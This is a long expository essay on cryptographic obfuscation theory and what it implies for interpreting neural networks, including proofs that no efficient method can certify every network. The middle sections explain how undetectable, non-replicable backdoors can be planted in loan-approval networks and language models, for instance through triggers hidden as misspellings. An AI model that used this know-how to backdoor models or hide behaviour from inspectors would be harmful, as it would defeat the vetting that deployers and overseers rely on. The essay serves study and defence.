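# Program obfuscation theory as a worst-case model of uninterpretable neural networks

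## What program obfuscation is, and how a neural network counts as a program

Program obfuscation means rewriting a computer program so that its code is hard to understand but it still computes the same function. Programmers have done this by hand for decades, to protect commercial software and sometimes for fun, as in a contest for unreadable C programs. Around 2001, cryptographers began studying it as a mathematical problem. They wanted to know whether a program could be rewritten so thoroughly that nobody with a realistic amount of computing time could work out how the original did its job. They now have strong evidence that the answer is yes for one precise version of that question.

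A neural network is a program too. Its behaviour depends on a large collection of numbers, called weights, which are set by training. Training usually uses gradient descent, which adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error on a set of examples. The finished weights have no comments or variable names. Interpretability is the attempt to learn from them how the network computes its output and what it will do on untried inputs. In *Theory and AI Alignment*, the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson frames this aim as the question of what you can learn from the weights in polynomial time that you could not learn just by running the network on inputs of your choice. Obfuscation theory studies the same question for programs in general. Its theorems apply to neural networks only if a network is a program in the sense the theorems use.

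### Networks and circuits

Cryptographers mostly state their results for Boolean circuits. A Boolean circuit takes a fixed number of bits and passes them through gates (AND, OR, NOT) wired together without loops. Its size is the number of gates. Any program that runs for a bounded time on inputs of a fixed length can be converted into such a circuit with only polynomial growth in size.

A network consists of units in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds them up with a constant, and applies a simple nonlinear function. The commonest such function is ReLU, where ReLU(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. One unit is enough to imitate a gate. The NAND gate outputs 0 when both its inputs are 1, and outputs 1 otherwise, and for bits x and y

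NAND(x, y) = 1 − ReLU(x + y − 1).

There are only four cases to check.

| x | y | x + y − 1 | ReLU(x + y − 1) | 1 − ReLU(x + y − 1) | NAND(x, y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

One can rewrite any Boolean circuit using only NAND gates, then replace each gate with a ReLU unit. The next layer's weights and constants account for the "1 −", and a few extra units carry bits forward to later layers that need them. The resulting network computes exactly what the circuit did and is about the same size.

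That works for inputs that are exactly 0 or 1. Given 0.5 and 0.9, the same unit outputs 0.6, which is not the value of any gate. Many networks take real numbers such as pixel brightnesses, so the general translation has to handle rounding. Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024) show how to do this in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*. To turn a network into a circuit, they keep only the first k binary digits of each of the n inputs, which lie between 0 and 1. They assume that the network's output never moves more than L times as far as its input does (L is called a Lipschitz constant). An efficient algorithm then produces a circuit whose size is polynomial in n, k and the size of the network, and whose output is within L/2^k of the network's. Each extra digit halves this bound. To turn a circuit into a network, they start from a circuit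 whose output changes by at most ε between neighbouring inputs, and build a network of polynomial size that stays within 2ε of it everywhere. Language models are easier to translate because they read text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) from a finite vocabulary, so their inputs are already discrete.

With these two translations, obfuscating a neural network means converting the trained network into a circuit, obfuscating the circuit, and converting the result back into a network. Kalavasis and colleagues state this as a theorem, which assumes that an obfuscator for circuits exists. The theorem establishes that networks with obfuscated weights exist under that assumption, but not whether ordinary training ever produces one.

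### What a reader of the weights may do, and for how long

Someone with black-box access to a network can only choose inputs and observe outputs, while someone with white-box access also has the architecture and weights. An obfuscator is supposed to close the gap between the two, which can be very wide. Suppose a program stores a secret 128-bit string and outputs 1 only when its input matches the string. A person with black-box access would have to guess among 2^128 possibilities, but with white-box access to plainly written code, they could read the string in the code.

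Obfuscation can only work against readers with limited time. A reader with unlimited time could run the program on every input, so the theory considers efficient readers, whose running time is polynomial in the size of the program. This includes running times far beyond anything practical, so proving that a task is impossible for such readers is a strong result. Cryptographers also fix a security parameter λ, which works like the length of a key. Honest users do work polynomial in λ, and an attacker's chance of success should be negligible in λ, meaning that for every constant c it eventually falls below 1/λ^c as λ grows. For example, 1/2^λ is negligible, but 1/λ^10 is not.

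A one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to invert on random inputs. Multiplication of two large primes is the standard candidate, because no efficient method is known for recovering the primes from their product. Cryptographers can use any one-way function to build a pseudorandom generator, an efficient function that stretches a short random seed into a longer string that looks random to every efficient test. If the generator stretches λ bits to 2λ, at most 2^λ of the 2^(2λ) strings of the longer length are outputs, so it can't produce nearly any of them. Trying every seed would show whether a given string is an output, but this takes too long to be feasible, and no efficient test can reliably tell outputs from random strings.

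"Looks random" is a case of computational indistinguishability, the notion on which the rest of the theory stands. Two distributions P and Q are computationally indistinguishable if, for every efficient algorithm A that outputs a single bit,

|Pr[A(Z) = 1 for Z drawn from P] − Pr[A(Z) = 1 for Z drawn from Q]| ≤ negl(λ),

where negl(λ) stands for some negligible function. In words, no efficient test behaves noticeably differently on samples from P than on samples from Q. For the generator, P is its output on a random seed and Q is a uniformly random string of the same length. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, and a proof would settle the P versus NP problem, so everything built on them is conditional.

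### Two definitions of obfuscation

The older and more demanding definition comes from Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2012), in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, the journal version of a paper they first presented in 2001. A virtual black-box obfuscator O is a randomized algorithm that turns a circuit C into a circuit O(C). The new circuit has to compute the same function and may be at most polynomially larger. The security condition is that for every efficient algorithm A there exist an efficient algorithm S and a negligible function α such that, for every circuit C,

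|Pr[A(O(C)) = 1] − Pr[S^C(1^|C|) = 1]| ≤ α(|C|).

Here A receives the obfuscated code and outputs one bit, such as whether it thinks the program contains a stored password. The superscript C means that S, the simulator, can only query the circuit, and the string of |C| ones is the conventional way to give S the circuit's size. If S reproduces A's answers with almost the same probabilities, then having the code helped A no more than being able to run the program would have.

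The definition restricts the output to one bit because versions that allow longer outputs fail trivially. Anyone holding O(C) can output O(C) itself, which is a working program for the function, and for many functions nobody could produce such a program from queries. Barak and colleagues therefore chose as weak a requirement as they could, and proved that no general-purpose obfuscator meets even that. The definition deliberately doesn't hide what queries reveal, so if a few queries determine a function completely, a virtual black-box obfuscation of it reveals the function completely too.

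Indistinguishability obfuscation, or iO, is one of two weaker notions that the same authors proposed in its place. It again requires an efficient algorithm that preserves the function exactly. Its security condition compares two programs with each other and has no simulator. For any two circuits C₀ and C₁ of the same size with C₀(x) = C₁(x) on every input x, and any efficient algorithm D,

|Pr[D(iO(C₀)) = 1] − Pr[D(iO(C₁)) = 1]| ≤ negl(λ).

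The parity function outputs 1 when an odd number of its n input bits are 1. One circuit for it goes through the bits from left to right, combining each with the result so far. Another combines the bits in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on until one bit is left. Both use n − 1 XOR gates (an XOR gate outputs 1 when its two inputs differ), so they have the same size. The two circuits are visibly different, but after iO is applied to one of them, no efficient reader can tell which one it was. iO therefore hides a program's mechanism, meaning how it computes its output rather than which output it computes.

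One slow obfuscation method goes through all circuits in alphabetical order and outputs the first one that computes the same function as C. It outputs the same string for C₀ and C₁, so the output cannot reveal which circuit it came from. Known ways of finding that string take exponential time. An efficient obfuscator instead produces different outputs for C₀ and C₁ that efficient tests cannot tell apart.

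The guarantee does not ensure that any particular fact stays secret, but Goldwasser and Rothblum showed in 2007 that it is as good as an efficient obfuscator can offer. If some other method hides a secret of C by rewriting it as C′, we can pad C with idle gates until it matches C′ in size. The two compute the same function, so efficient readers cannot tell iO(C) from iO(C′). This means iO(C′) reveals anything that iO(C) reveals, and a reader who has C′ could compute iO(C′). So iO applied to the padded C hides whatever C′ hides.

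iO alone does not make code hard to understand. If P equalled NP, iO would exist because the alphabetically first equivalent circuit would be quick to find, but every one-way function would be easy to invert. Theorems that use iO to hide something therefore usually also assume that one-way functions exist, as Kalavasis and colleagues do.

### From a one-way compiler to the assumptions of 2026

People wanted to obfuscate programs before obfuscation had a formal definition. In the 1976 paper that introduced public-key cryptography, Diffie and Hellman suggested a "one-way compiler" that would translate an encryption program into incomprehensible machine code, which its owner could then publish. A 2001 paper by Barak and colleagues proved that no obfuscator can do this for every program in the virtual black-box sense. It left open whether iO is possible, and that question stayed open for twelve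 years.

Garg and colleagues published the first candidate construction of iO in 2013. It relied on multilinear maps, then a new tool for doing limited arithmetic on encoded numbers, and attackers later broke the assumption behind it. *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* (Jain, Lin and Sahai, 2020) describes the many proposals that followed. Each needed a hardness assumption invented for the purpose, and cryptanalysts broke several of these assumptions. By then, over a hundred papers had used iO, though no one was sure it existed.

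Jain and colleagues changed this. They constructed iO from four assumptions that cryptographers had introduced earlier and for other ends:

- Learning with errors (LWE), from 2005. Publish a random matrix A together with sA + e mod p, where s is a secret vector and e a vector of small random errors. No efficient test can tell the second item from a uniformly random vector.
- Learning parity with noise (LPN) over large fields. The set-up is the same, except that the errors are rare and, where they occur, arbitrary. This is the problem of decoding random linear codes, which goes back to the 1950s and on which there has been almost no algorithmic progress.
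- A pseudorandom generator in which every output bit depends on only a constant number of seed bits, and whose output is longer than its seed n by a polynomial factor (n^(1+τ) bits for some τ > 0). Goldreich proposed such generators in 2000.
- SXDH, from 2005, which concerns pairs of algebraic groups linked by a bilinear map. Given g^x and g^y in either group, no efficient test can tell g^(xy) from a random element.

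They need these problems to resist attackers who run for subexponential time, 2^(λ^c) for some constant c > 0, not just polynomial time. The resulting iO is also secure against subexponential-time attackers, and some applications rely on this. In *How to use Polynomially-Hard iO*, Dujmovic, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) have since shown how to avoid needing this stronger security in several cases, including a form of obfuscation for programs with inputs of unbounded length.

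How does the construction stand now? Later work brought the four assumptions down to three, by dropping LWE and changing the one about bilinear maps. Hsieh, Jain and Lin (2025), in *Lattice-Based Post-quantum iO from Circular Security with Random Opening Assumption*, treat the result as the state of the art and have two complaints about it: it combines three different kinds of mathematics, and its use of bilinear maps leaves it open to attack by quantum computers. (Known constructions are also far too slow to use.)

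Replacements that would survive a quantum computer are much less well established. Most start from LWE, which cryptographers believe to be safe against quantum attack, and add published "hints" about the encoded values. The hints are hard to avoid, since an obfuscated program must reveal its outputs in the clear, but they have also been the weak spot. Hsieh and colleagues report attacks or counterexamples against all the earlier simple assumptions of this type, and propose a new one designed to avoid the known lines of attack. *Registered Attribute-Based Encryption with Publicly Verifiable Certified Deletion, Everlasting Security, and More* (2026) mentions another candidate, based on the older NTRU assumption and a new variant of LWE. In *Zeroizing attacks against evasive and circular evasive LWE*, Agrawal, Modi and colleagues broke a related assumption that many cryptographers had considered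 safe. Branco, Jain and Srinivasan (2025), in *Obfuscating Pseudorandom Functions is Post-Quantum Complete*, call the existence of post-quantum iO the main pressing question of the area.

Even LWE came into doubt in the summer of 2026, when a preprint claimed a fast quantum algorithm for the dihedral coset problem, whose difficulty bears on lattice cryptography generally. The claim seems to have failed, since *Is Some Lattice-Based Post-Quantum Cryptography Broken?* (fprox, 2026) reports that critical errors had been found by 15 August.

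The quantum gap probably matters less for interpretability than for cryptography, because cryptographers have to protect secrets against computers built decades from now. People who interpret networks today use ordinary computers, and iO's security against those rests on problems that have withstood attack for twenty years or longer.

### Three tasks that share the name interpretability

Whether obfuscation is a problem for interpretability depends on what we want interpretability to do. Kalavasis and colleagues describe a bank that buys a loan-approval network from a consultancy and worries that the consultancy has planted a backdoor that guarantees a loan to any applicant who changes a few harmless-looking details in the right way. The bank might want any of three things from the weights.

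It might want an explanation of the mechanism by which the network gets from an application to a decision, one that a person can follow and use to predict what changing the inputs or the weights would do.

The bank might want a certificate that no input causes bad behaviour. The certificate would have to cover every possible application, including those nobody will ever submit. It need not explain anything, so a long formal proof that no person could read would be enough.

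The bank might instead want a flag for unusual approvals. The network has just approved an application, and the bank wants to know whether the usual mechanism or an unusual one produced the approval. Flagging doesn't require explaining either mechanism or guaranteeing anything about other inputs. A flagger also has a large advantage, because it already has the input that might be suspicious. With the 128-bit password program from earlier, a certifier has to establish whether any string unlocks it, while a flagger only has to notice when someone enters one that does.

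Success at one of these tasks can help with another, but a proof that one is impossible does not by itself show that the others are. The parity example is about explanation, so it gives the bank no reason to think that certificates or flags are impossible.

Certification has its own difficulty, which is easy to confuse with obfuscation, though Aaronson mentions both and keeps them separate. Deciding whether any input makes a network output 1 is NP-hard, which means that an efficient method for it would yield efficient methods for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. This is because the NAND translation can turn any logical formula, written as a circuit, into a network that outputs 1 on some input exactly when some assignment of true and false satisfies the formula. Deciding whether such an assignment exists is the classic NP-hard problem, called satisfiability or SAT.

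Nothing is hidden in this example. Labeling every unit of the network with the gate it imitates would fully explain the mechanism, but deciding whether any input gives output 1 would be exactly as hard as before. For parity, that question is easy, because any string with a single 1 gives output 1, yet after iO no efficient reader can tell which of the two circuits was obfuscated. The NP-hard question is about the function, so its answer is the same for every program that computes that function, whereas an obfuscator hides a fact about the code.

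The two obstacles also differ in how widely they apply. NP-hardness concerns the worst case, so if P and NP differ, no efficient method answers correctly for all networks, but some method might still answer correctly for nearly every network found in practice. Kalavasis and colleagues explain why this is too weak to hide a backdoor. If someone attaches a satisfiable formula to a network and uses the satisfying assignment as the trigger, the worst-case hardness of SAT does not guarantee secrecy, because for any fixed formula a trivial algorithm with the assignment written into it detects the backdoor. Secrecy requires a way to reliably generate hard instances at random, which SAT is not known to provide. Pseudorandom generators do provide one if one-way functions exist, and Kalavasis and colleagues use such a generator in place of the formula.

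Obfuscated networks may be a vanishingly small fraction of all networks, and in that sense a theorem about them is a theorem about the worst case. Within that fraction, however, the difficulty is typical. If we run the obfuscator on either parity circuit, with fresh random choices each time, an efficient reader trying to identify the original will do at most negligibly better than guessing.

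## The case that no method can interpret every network

Several theorists hold that no efficient method can interpret every neural network. One family of networks on which every efficient method fails would prove them right, and such families are easy to describe if indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) exists. The claim doesn't require that most networks be uninterpretable, or that any network now in use be.

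The argument has two parts. The first is about methods that explain a network's mechanism, and it assumes only that iO exists. The second is about methods that certify a network's behaviour, and it also assumes that a pseudorandom generator exists.

### Naming the mechanism

Suppose we had a universal interpreter, an efficient algorithm that takes the weights of any network and correctly identifies the mechanism behind its output. We could use it to attack indistinguishability obfuscation (iO).

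An interpreter can be tested on two circuits of equal size that compute the same function by different mechanisms, such as the parity circuits from the previous section. The chain goes through the bits from left to right, and the tree combines them in pairs. A tester tosses a coin to choose one of the circuits, obfuscates it, and converts the result into a network. The tester then gives the weights to the interpreter and checks whether it outputs "chain" or "tree".

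Each of these steps is efficient, so the whole procedure is an efficient test of the kind that iO has to withstand. Let p be the probability that the interpreter answers "tree" for an obfuscated tree, and q the probability that it answers "tree" for an obfuscated chain. Its overall chance of being right is

½p + ½(1 − q) = ½ + ½(p − q).

The security condition of iO requires the difference between p and q to be negligible, so the interpreter can do at most negligibly better than a coin flip. An interpreter that was right 51% of the time would have p − q = 0.02, which is enough to break iO. A universal interpreter would have p − q = 1, so it cannot exist if iO exists.

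The proof relies on a non-cryptographic premise that is open to dispute, namely that "chain" is the right answer for an obfuscated chain. The slow obfuscator from the previous section, for example, turns the chain and the tree into the same circuit, so an interpreter could describe that circuit fully and accurately and still fail the test. The definition of iO also doesn't specify how much of the original mechanism an efficient obfuscator preserves. Strictly, then, the proof shows that no efficient reader can recover how a program worked before obfuscation.

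Confusing the chain with the tree also does little harm to someone who only wants to predict outputs, since the two agree on every input. A difference in behavior between two networks is more worrying. An obfuscator has to preserve each network's function, so it can't erase such a difference, but it can help hide it.

### Certifying the behaviour

A certifier is an efficient algorithm that reads a network's weights and accepts the network only if no input makes it misbehave. For simplicity, we assume that each network outputs a single bit and that an output of 1 counts as misbehaviour. As before, we can work with circuits and convert them into networks at the end.

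Let G be a pseudorandom generator that stretches n bits to 2n bits, and consider two programs that take n-bit inputs:

- C₀ outputs 0 on every input.
- C_y has a string y of 2n bits written into it. On input x it computes G(x), and it outputs 1 if the result equals y and 0 otherwise.

Pad C₀ with idle gates until it is as large as C_y.

Now choose y uniformly at random from all 2^(2n) strings of its length. C_y can misbehave only if y happens to be an output of G. The generator has at most 2^n outputs, one for each seed, so

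Pr[G(x) = y for some x] ≤ 2^n / 2^(2n) = 2^(−n).

For n = 128 there are 2^256 possible strings, or about 1.2 × 10^77, and at most 2^128 of them, about 3.4 × 10^38, are outputs of G. The probability that C_y outputs anything other than 0 on some input is therefore at most about 2.9 × 10^(−39). Otherwise, C_y outputs 0 on every input, as C₀ does. The two programs then have the same size and compute the same function, so no efficient reader can tell their obfuscations apart. This step relies only on iO and counting.

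Suppose instead that y = G(s) for a random seed s. The program now has a trigger, because on input s it computes G(s), which matches y, so it outputs 1.

Suppose some efficient reader could notice this change. Then anyone could test whether a string z was random or came from G by building C_z, obfuscating it, and showing the result to the reader. The program would be harmless if z was random and would contain a trigger if z came from G, so the reader's verdict would be an efficient test for outputs of G. By definition, a pseudorandom generator has no such test. This step assumes that G is secure, and therefore that one-way functions exist.

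| Program the reader receives, after obfuscation | Does any input give 1? | What a reader must break to tell it from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| C₀ | No | – |
| C_y with y random | No, except with probability at most 2^(−n) | iO |
| C_y with y = G(s) | Yes, the input s | The generator G |

Adding up the two steps gives, for every efficient reader D,

|Pr[D(iO(C₀)) = 1] − Pr[D(iO(C_G(s))) = 1]| ≤ 2^(−n) + negl(λ) + negl(n),

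where λ is the obfuscator's security parameter. The programs in the top and bottom rows compute different functions, so the definition of iO offers no direct guarantee about them. The middle row connects them. Its program almost always computes the same function as C₀, and it differs from the program with the trigger only in a string that no efficient test can tell from random.

This argument works only because G's output is much longer than its seed. If G added just one bit, up to half of all strings y could be outputs, so C_y with a random y might have a trigger half the time, and the comparison with C₀ would fail. When G doubles the length, the fraction of strings that are outputs shrinks exponentially as n grows.

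A certifier that never makes a dangerous mistake has to reject the obfuscated program with the trigger. If it accepted the obfuscated C₀ with noticeable probability, one could use its verdicts to distinguish the two programs, which no efficient algorithm can do. So it has to reject the obfuscated C₀ almost every time, even though that program always outputs 0. A certifier that accepts the obfuscated C₀ half the time will also accept obfuscated programs with triggers about half the time.

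Knowing that a trigger exists hardly helps a reader find it. If an efficient algorithm could find s from the obfuscated code with noticeable probability, we could run it on an unknown program and try the input it returned. C₀ would never output 1 on that input, but the triggered program sometimes would, so we could again tell the two apart. Random search is also impractical. If s is the only input that works, a tester who had tried a billion billion inputs every second since the Big Bang would have had about one chance in 800 of finding it. Recognising s when somebody submits it is far easier, and the proof does not rule it out.

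The generator prevents certification even without iO. If the code of C_y is readable, a reader can see the stored string and the comparison but still can't tell whether any seed matches the string. A careful reader could, however, reject the program because the comparison is suspicious. iO removes this warning sign by making the program look like one with no comparison in it.

iO without the generator would be of little use. As the previous section explained, iO would exist even if P equalled NP, and a reader could then recover s from G(s).

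### Planting a trigger in a working network

Nobody would deploy C₀, but Kalavasis and colleagues show that the same trick works with a useful network, such as one that makes loan decisions for the bank in the previous section.

They treat a backdoor attack as a pair of algorithms. The first, Backdoor, takes a trained network and returns an altered network and a secret key. The second, Activate, takes an input and the key and returns a slightly changed input on which the altered network gives the output the attacker wants. The consultancy would run Backdoor once, before delivering the network to the bank, and then sell uses of Activate to applicants.

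An attack like this is easy to build, but it is also easy to catch if the key is stored in the weights in plain form. The interesting attacks are therefore the undetectable ones, which Goldwasser and colleagues defined in 2022. A backdoor is undetectable with respect to a training procedure Train if no efficient algorithm can tell networks produced by Train from networks produced by the attacker's procedure, Backdoor. It is white-box undetectable if this holds even for algorithms that can inspect the network's weights and architecture, and black-box undetectable if it holds only for algorithms limited to querying the network. Goldwasser and colleagues also showed how to add black-box undetectable backdoors to any network, but their white-box results covered only a few special training procedures.

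The definition of an undetectable backdoor compares the backdoored network with one that an honest developer would have produced by a stated procedure. The same backdoor can therefore be undetectable under one procedure and obvious under another.

In the construction, the leading digits of the input numbers carry the loan application. The last digits are too small to affect an honest decision, which leaves room in them for a seed and a digital signature. (A digital signature is a string that anyone can check against a message but that only the holder of a secret key can produce.) Write C for the honest network's circuit, Ĉ for a circuit that produces the attacker's chosen output, and a for the leading digits. The backdoored circuit computes

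- Ĉ(a), if G(seed) = G(s) and the signature on a is valid;
- C(a), otherwise.

The condition on the seed is the trigger from C_y. The signature protects the consultancy's business. Without it, an applicant who had bought one altered application could copy s from it into any number of others. Because every application needs its own signature, seeing any number of altered applications doesn't help anyone make a new one. Kalavasis and colleagues call this property non-replicability.

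Their theorem assumes that one-way functions and iO exist. It applies to any ε > 0 and every trained network whose output changes at a bounded rate as its input changes. Each such network has a polynomial-time backdoor attack that is both non-replicable and white-box undetectable with respect to a pipeline that trains a network and then obfuscates it. Activate changes each input number by at most ε and brings the output to within ε of a value the attacker fixed in advance. The proof of undetectability uses the same three programs as before, with C in place of C₀. When a random string replaces G(s), the condition on the seed can almost never hold, so the backdoored circuit computes the same function as C, and iO makes their obfuscated versions look alike.

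A prompt has no trailing digits, so a version for language models has to put the seed somewhere else. Kalavasis and colleagues assume that bits can be hidden in text. Their example is typing errors, where a word's normal spelling stands for 0 and a common misspelling for 1. A prompt with 128 such words could then carry a 128-bit seed. The delivered model contains an honest language model and a malicious one, and the hidden seed switches from the first to the second. This version leaves out the signatures, so anyone who sees one triggering prompt can reuse its seed.

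In these theorems, an honest developer trains a network by any method and then obfuscates it before releasing it, which is very different from ordinary training. The theorems require this step because otherwise only the backdoored network would look like an obfuscated circuit, and the bank could reject the consultancy's network for that reason alone.

Kalavasis and colleagues think an honest firm might obfuscate its networks to protect its intellectual property or to stop others from extracting training data from the weights. They compare this with Microsoft's practice of distributing Office as machine code without the source. The motive is believable, but Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa call the iO constructions "far from practical" and find even the honest networks in them contrived. Their own backdoor, in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), needs no obfuscator.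 In the published version of their paper, Kalavasis and colleagues themselves consider it unlikely that anyone could plant white-box undetectable backdoors under arbitrary training procedures.

The theorem gives the bank a reason to refuse obfuscated networks, which the bank could never vet, but no reason to distrust a network that came straight from gradient descent. The claim that no method can interpret every network still holds, because obfuscated networks are networks too. A method that rejected obfuscated networks and interpreted all others would still be very useful, though not universal.

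### Hiding failure on half of all inputs

A trigger that works on one input in 2^128 does not measurably change a network's average performance. It matters only if someone who knows the trigger uses it. So one might hope that the weights at least reveal how well a network performs overall.

They don't always, as Moitra, Mossel and Sandon showed in *Spoofing Generalization* (2021), three years before the work on loan approvals. They ask whether someone who receives a network that fits its training data perfectly can tell if it will also do well on new data. In one of their examples, a drug company runs a large study comparing two treatments for a complex disease and publishes a model along with the data. The model fits the data, but the company may have tampered with the model's recommendations for other patients. Doctors could check by running their own study, but that might be prohibitively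 expensive.

To capture this, Moitra and colleagues set up a problem in which everyone knows the distribution of inputs and anyone can check whether a given input is valid, but an outsider can't efficiently generate new valid inputs. A learning algorithm "strongly spoofs" a target function f, which labels each input 0 or 1, if the program it outputs meets these conditions:

- It agrees with f on every training example.
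- With probability ½ it agrees with f on all valid inputs, and with probability ½ it agrees with f on only half of them, which is no better than guessing.
- No efficient algorithm that receives the training examples and the program's code can tell which of these happened with accuracy above 2/3.

Strong spoofing is provably possible for any polynomial number of training examples if indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) exists and there is a signature scheme in which each message has exactly one valid signature.

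In the proof, nearly every valid input outside the training set contains a signature that appears nowhere in the training examples and takes the secret key to compute. If a reader could distinguish two obfuscated programs that differ only on inputs containing some unseen signature σ, someone without the key could use that reader to learn σ one bit at a time. They would write a program that checks whether its input contains the valid signature, which requires no secret, and then behaves differently depending on whether the signature's first bit is 1 or 0. They would obfuscate the program, show it to the reader, and learn the first bit from the reader's answer. Repeating this for each bit would forge the whole signature. A secure scheme makes that infeasible, so no efficient reader can tell what an obfuscated program does on inputs with unseen signatures.

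As in the proof that uses the trigger s, the program can recognise a secret that its reader cannot produce. But in this proof, nearly all of the program's behaviour outside the training set depends on the secret.

The result also bears on research into why large networks do well on new data. Researchers have proposed formulas that bound a network's error in terms of its weights, such as products of certain norms of the weight matrices. The theorem by Moitra and colleagues implies that no efficiently computable function of the weights controls that error for every network.

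They also prove a weaker result that requires neither iO nor any other unproven assumption. Fix any constant c, and consider readers who run for at most about n^c steps. A network's maker who can use a larger polynomial amount of time can spoof all of them, meaning that each reader fails at infinitely many sizes n. A result without assumptions has to give the maker some advantage of this kind. If every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory were also solvable in polynomial time, which nobody has disproved, an efficient reader could estimate the accuracy of any program directly. The weaker result would hold even if someone broke every candidate for iO, but it doesn't apply to a reader who can run for longer than the maker.

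Both results depend on new examples being hard to obtain. Where they are easy to obtain, anyone can expose a spoofed network by testing it on a few dozen of them, without looking at the weights. A network that fails only on a rare trigger would pass that test, and any feasible amount of further testing. The spoofing construction complements this one by hiding a massive failure when there are no new examples to test with.

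### How its proponents put the case

Aaronson stated the view in an October 2025 talk, which he wrote up that December. He said theorists "certainly expect" that, in the worst case, some information about a network's behaviour "could be cryptographically obfuscated". He gave no proof, but the claim follows from the trigger argument, assuming iO and one-way functions exist.

He also described a benign use of the same technique. Developers could train a model with a hidden shutdown command, such as ROSEBUD456, and use it if the model ever became dangerous. If they obfuscated the command well enough, even the model would need an astronomical amount of time to find it by examining its own weights. The "efficient reader" in these proofs can be any polynomial-time algorithm, including an AI system built to interpret other AI systems, so automating interpretability would not get around the result.

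A staff member at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small non-profit research group in Berkeley, makes a similar statement about a problem that threatens ARC's own work. ARC wants to estimate from a network's weights how often the network would do something catastrophic, without having to observe a catastrophe in tests. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), the staff member, writing for himself, notes that most cryptographers believe in iO and concludes that if someone could adversarially obfuscate a model's weights, "standard mechanistic analysis would be hopeless in the worst case".

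ARC proposes to avoid this problem by watching the network while it trains and recording each new structure as it forms. The proofs don't rule this out, because they are about a reader who has only the finished weights. If whoever obfuscated C₀ had kept the original program and recorded the obfuscator's random choices, anyone with that information could run the obfuscator again, get exactly the same code, and so verify that the program is harmless. No efficient certifier can safely accept the program without that information.

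The post describes iO as preventing an efficient observer from learning anything about the original algorithm beyond its input-output behaviour, which is stronger than the definition. That description is roughly the virtual black-box guarantee, which no obfuscator can give for every program. The arguments against a universal interpreter and a universal certifier use only the weaker guarantee of iO, so the error does not affect them. But iO does not imply that a reader of obfuscated weights would learn nothing beyond what queries reveal.

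## The case that the theorems prove less than they seem to

There are four reasons to think that obfuscation theory threatens interpretability less than the previous section suggests. First, for some programs, reading the code can always reveal more than queries do, however the code is rewritten. Second, indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) guarantees nothing about programs that behave differently. Third, a perfect obfuscator could in principle produce very tidy code. Fourth, the theorems don't establish how common unreadable networks are. All four points are consistent with the proofs, and defenders of the worst-case view can answer each of them.

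### Programs that no obfuscator can hide

A virtual black-box obfuscator would make a program's code no more informative than the ability to run it. Barak and colleagues proved that no obfuscator can do this for every program. Their proof starts from a pair of programs that share two secrets, random strings α and β of k bits each:

- Vault(x) outputs β if x = α, and a string of k zeros otherwise.
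- Checker(P) takes the code of a program P as its input. It outputs 1 if P(α) = β, and 0 otherwise.

Someone who has the obfuscated code of both programs can run Checker on Vault's code. Obfuscation doesn't change what a program computes, so Vault still maps α to β and Checker always outputs 1. They can get this answer without understanding any of the code.

Someone who can only query the programs has no code for Vault to give to Checker. Vault returns zeros unless they guess α, and any program they write has a 1 in 2^k chance of mapping α to β. After q queries, the chance of having received any nonzero answer is at most q/2^k. For k = 128 and a billion billion queries, that is about 3 in 10^21.

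If Vault is replaced with a program called Zero, which outputs k zeros on every input, someone limited to queries will almost certainly see no difference, but someone with the code will, because Checker outputs 0 when run on Zero (unless β happens to be all zeros). So the code reveals one bit that queries don't, which is whether the program is Vault or Zero. The virtual black-box definition forbids even this one-bit leak.

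To get a single program, we can join the two and add an input bit that selects which to run. A reader then makes two copies of the obfuscated code, fixes the bit so that one copy acts as Vault and the other as Checker, and runs the Checker copy on the Vault copy. This doesn't work for circuits, which accept only inputs of a fixed length, because the Vault copy is too long for the Checker copy's input.

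Barak and colleagues solved this by redesigning Checker so that it never takes a whole program as input. The new Checker gives out the bits of α in encrypted form. It also accepts two encrypted bits and the name of a gate, and returns the gate's output, again encrypted. If someone submits encrypted bits that decrypt to β, it reveals α. A reader with Vault's code can evaluate Vault on the encrypted α, one gate at a time, and submit the result. Someone limited to queries can't, because they don't know what Vault's gates are.

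The encryption requires one-way functions, but the final result doesn't depend on assuming that they exist. Anyone with an efficient virtual black-box obfuscator could use it to build a one-way function. So if there are no one-way functions, there are no efficient obfuscators of this kind either.

Barak and colleagues showed that, if one-way functions exist, there is a family of programs whose complete source code a reader can efficiently recover from any program that computes the same function. Obfuscating these programs fails even if the obfuscator has unlimited time or is allowed occasional errors. Under standard assumptions, such as the hardness of factoring, the programs can be constant-depth circuits of threshold gates, which output 1 when at least t of their inputs are 1. Two ReLU units can imitate such a gate, since ReLU(s − t + 1) − ReLU(s − t) is 1 when the number s of active inputs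 is at least t, and 0 otherwise. So for some neural networks with a fixed number of layers, a reader can efficiently recover the full design from the weights of any network that computes the same function.

These networks are very different from any that people want to interpret. A bank, for example, has no use for a loan-approval network that also outputs an encrypted secret and evaluates gates on it. Barak and colleagues call their counterexample "somewhat contrived". They also built signature and encryption schemes in which any program that signs or encrypts reveals the key, but they had to design this weakness into the schemes. Goldwasser and Rothblum (2007), in *On Best-Possible Obfuscation*, point out that the result leaves open whether almost every natural circuit can be obfuscated.

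The impossibility result refutes the claim that an obfuscator can make every network's weights useless to a reader. The worst-case view requires only that some networks can hide something important, and cryptographers know how to hide a secret trigger in the virtual black-box sense. Goldwasser and Rothblum list several ways to obfuscate a program that outputs 1 only on a single input p, like the 128-bit password program from the first section. In the simplest, the program stores R(p) instead of p, where R is a public function, and checks whether its input x satisfies R(x) = R(p). If R behaves like a random function, which is an idealisation, a reader can see that the program checks for a password but can only find the password by guessing. The same method works for programs that output a longer string on the secret input, as Vault does. Vault alone is therefore easy to hide, and the impossibility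 proof works only because it pairs Vault with Checker.

### Hiding how a network works and hiding what it does

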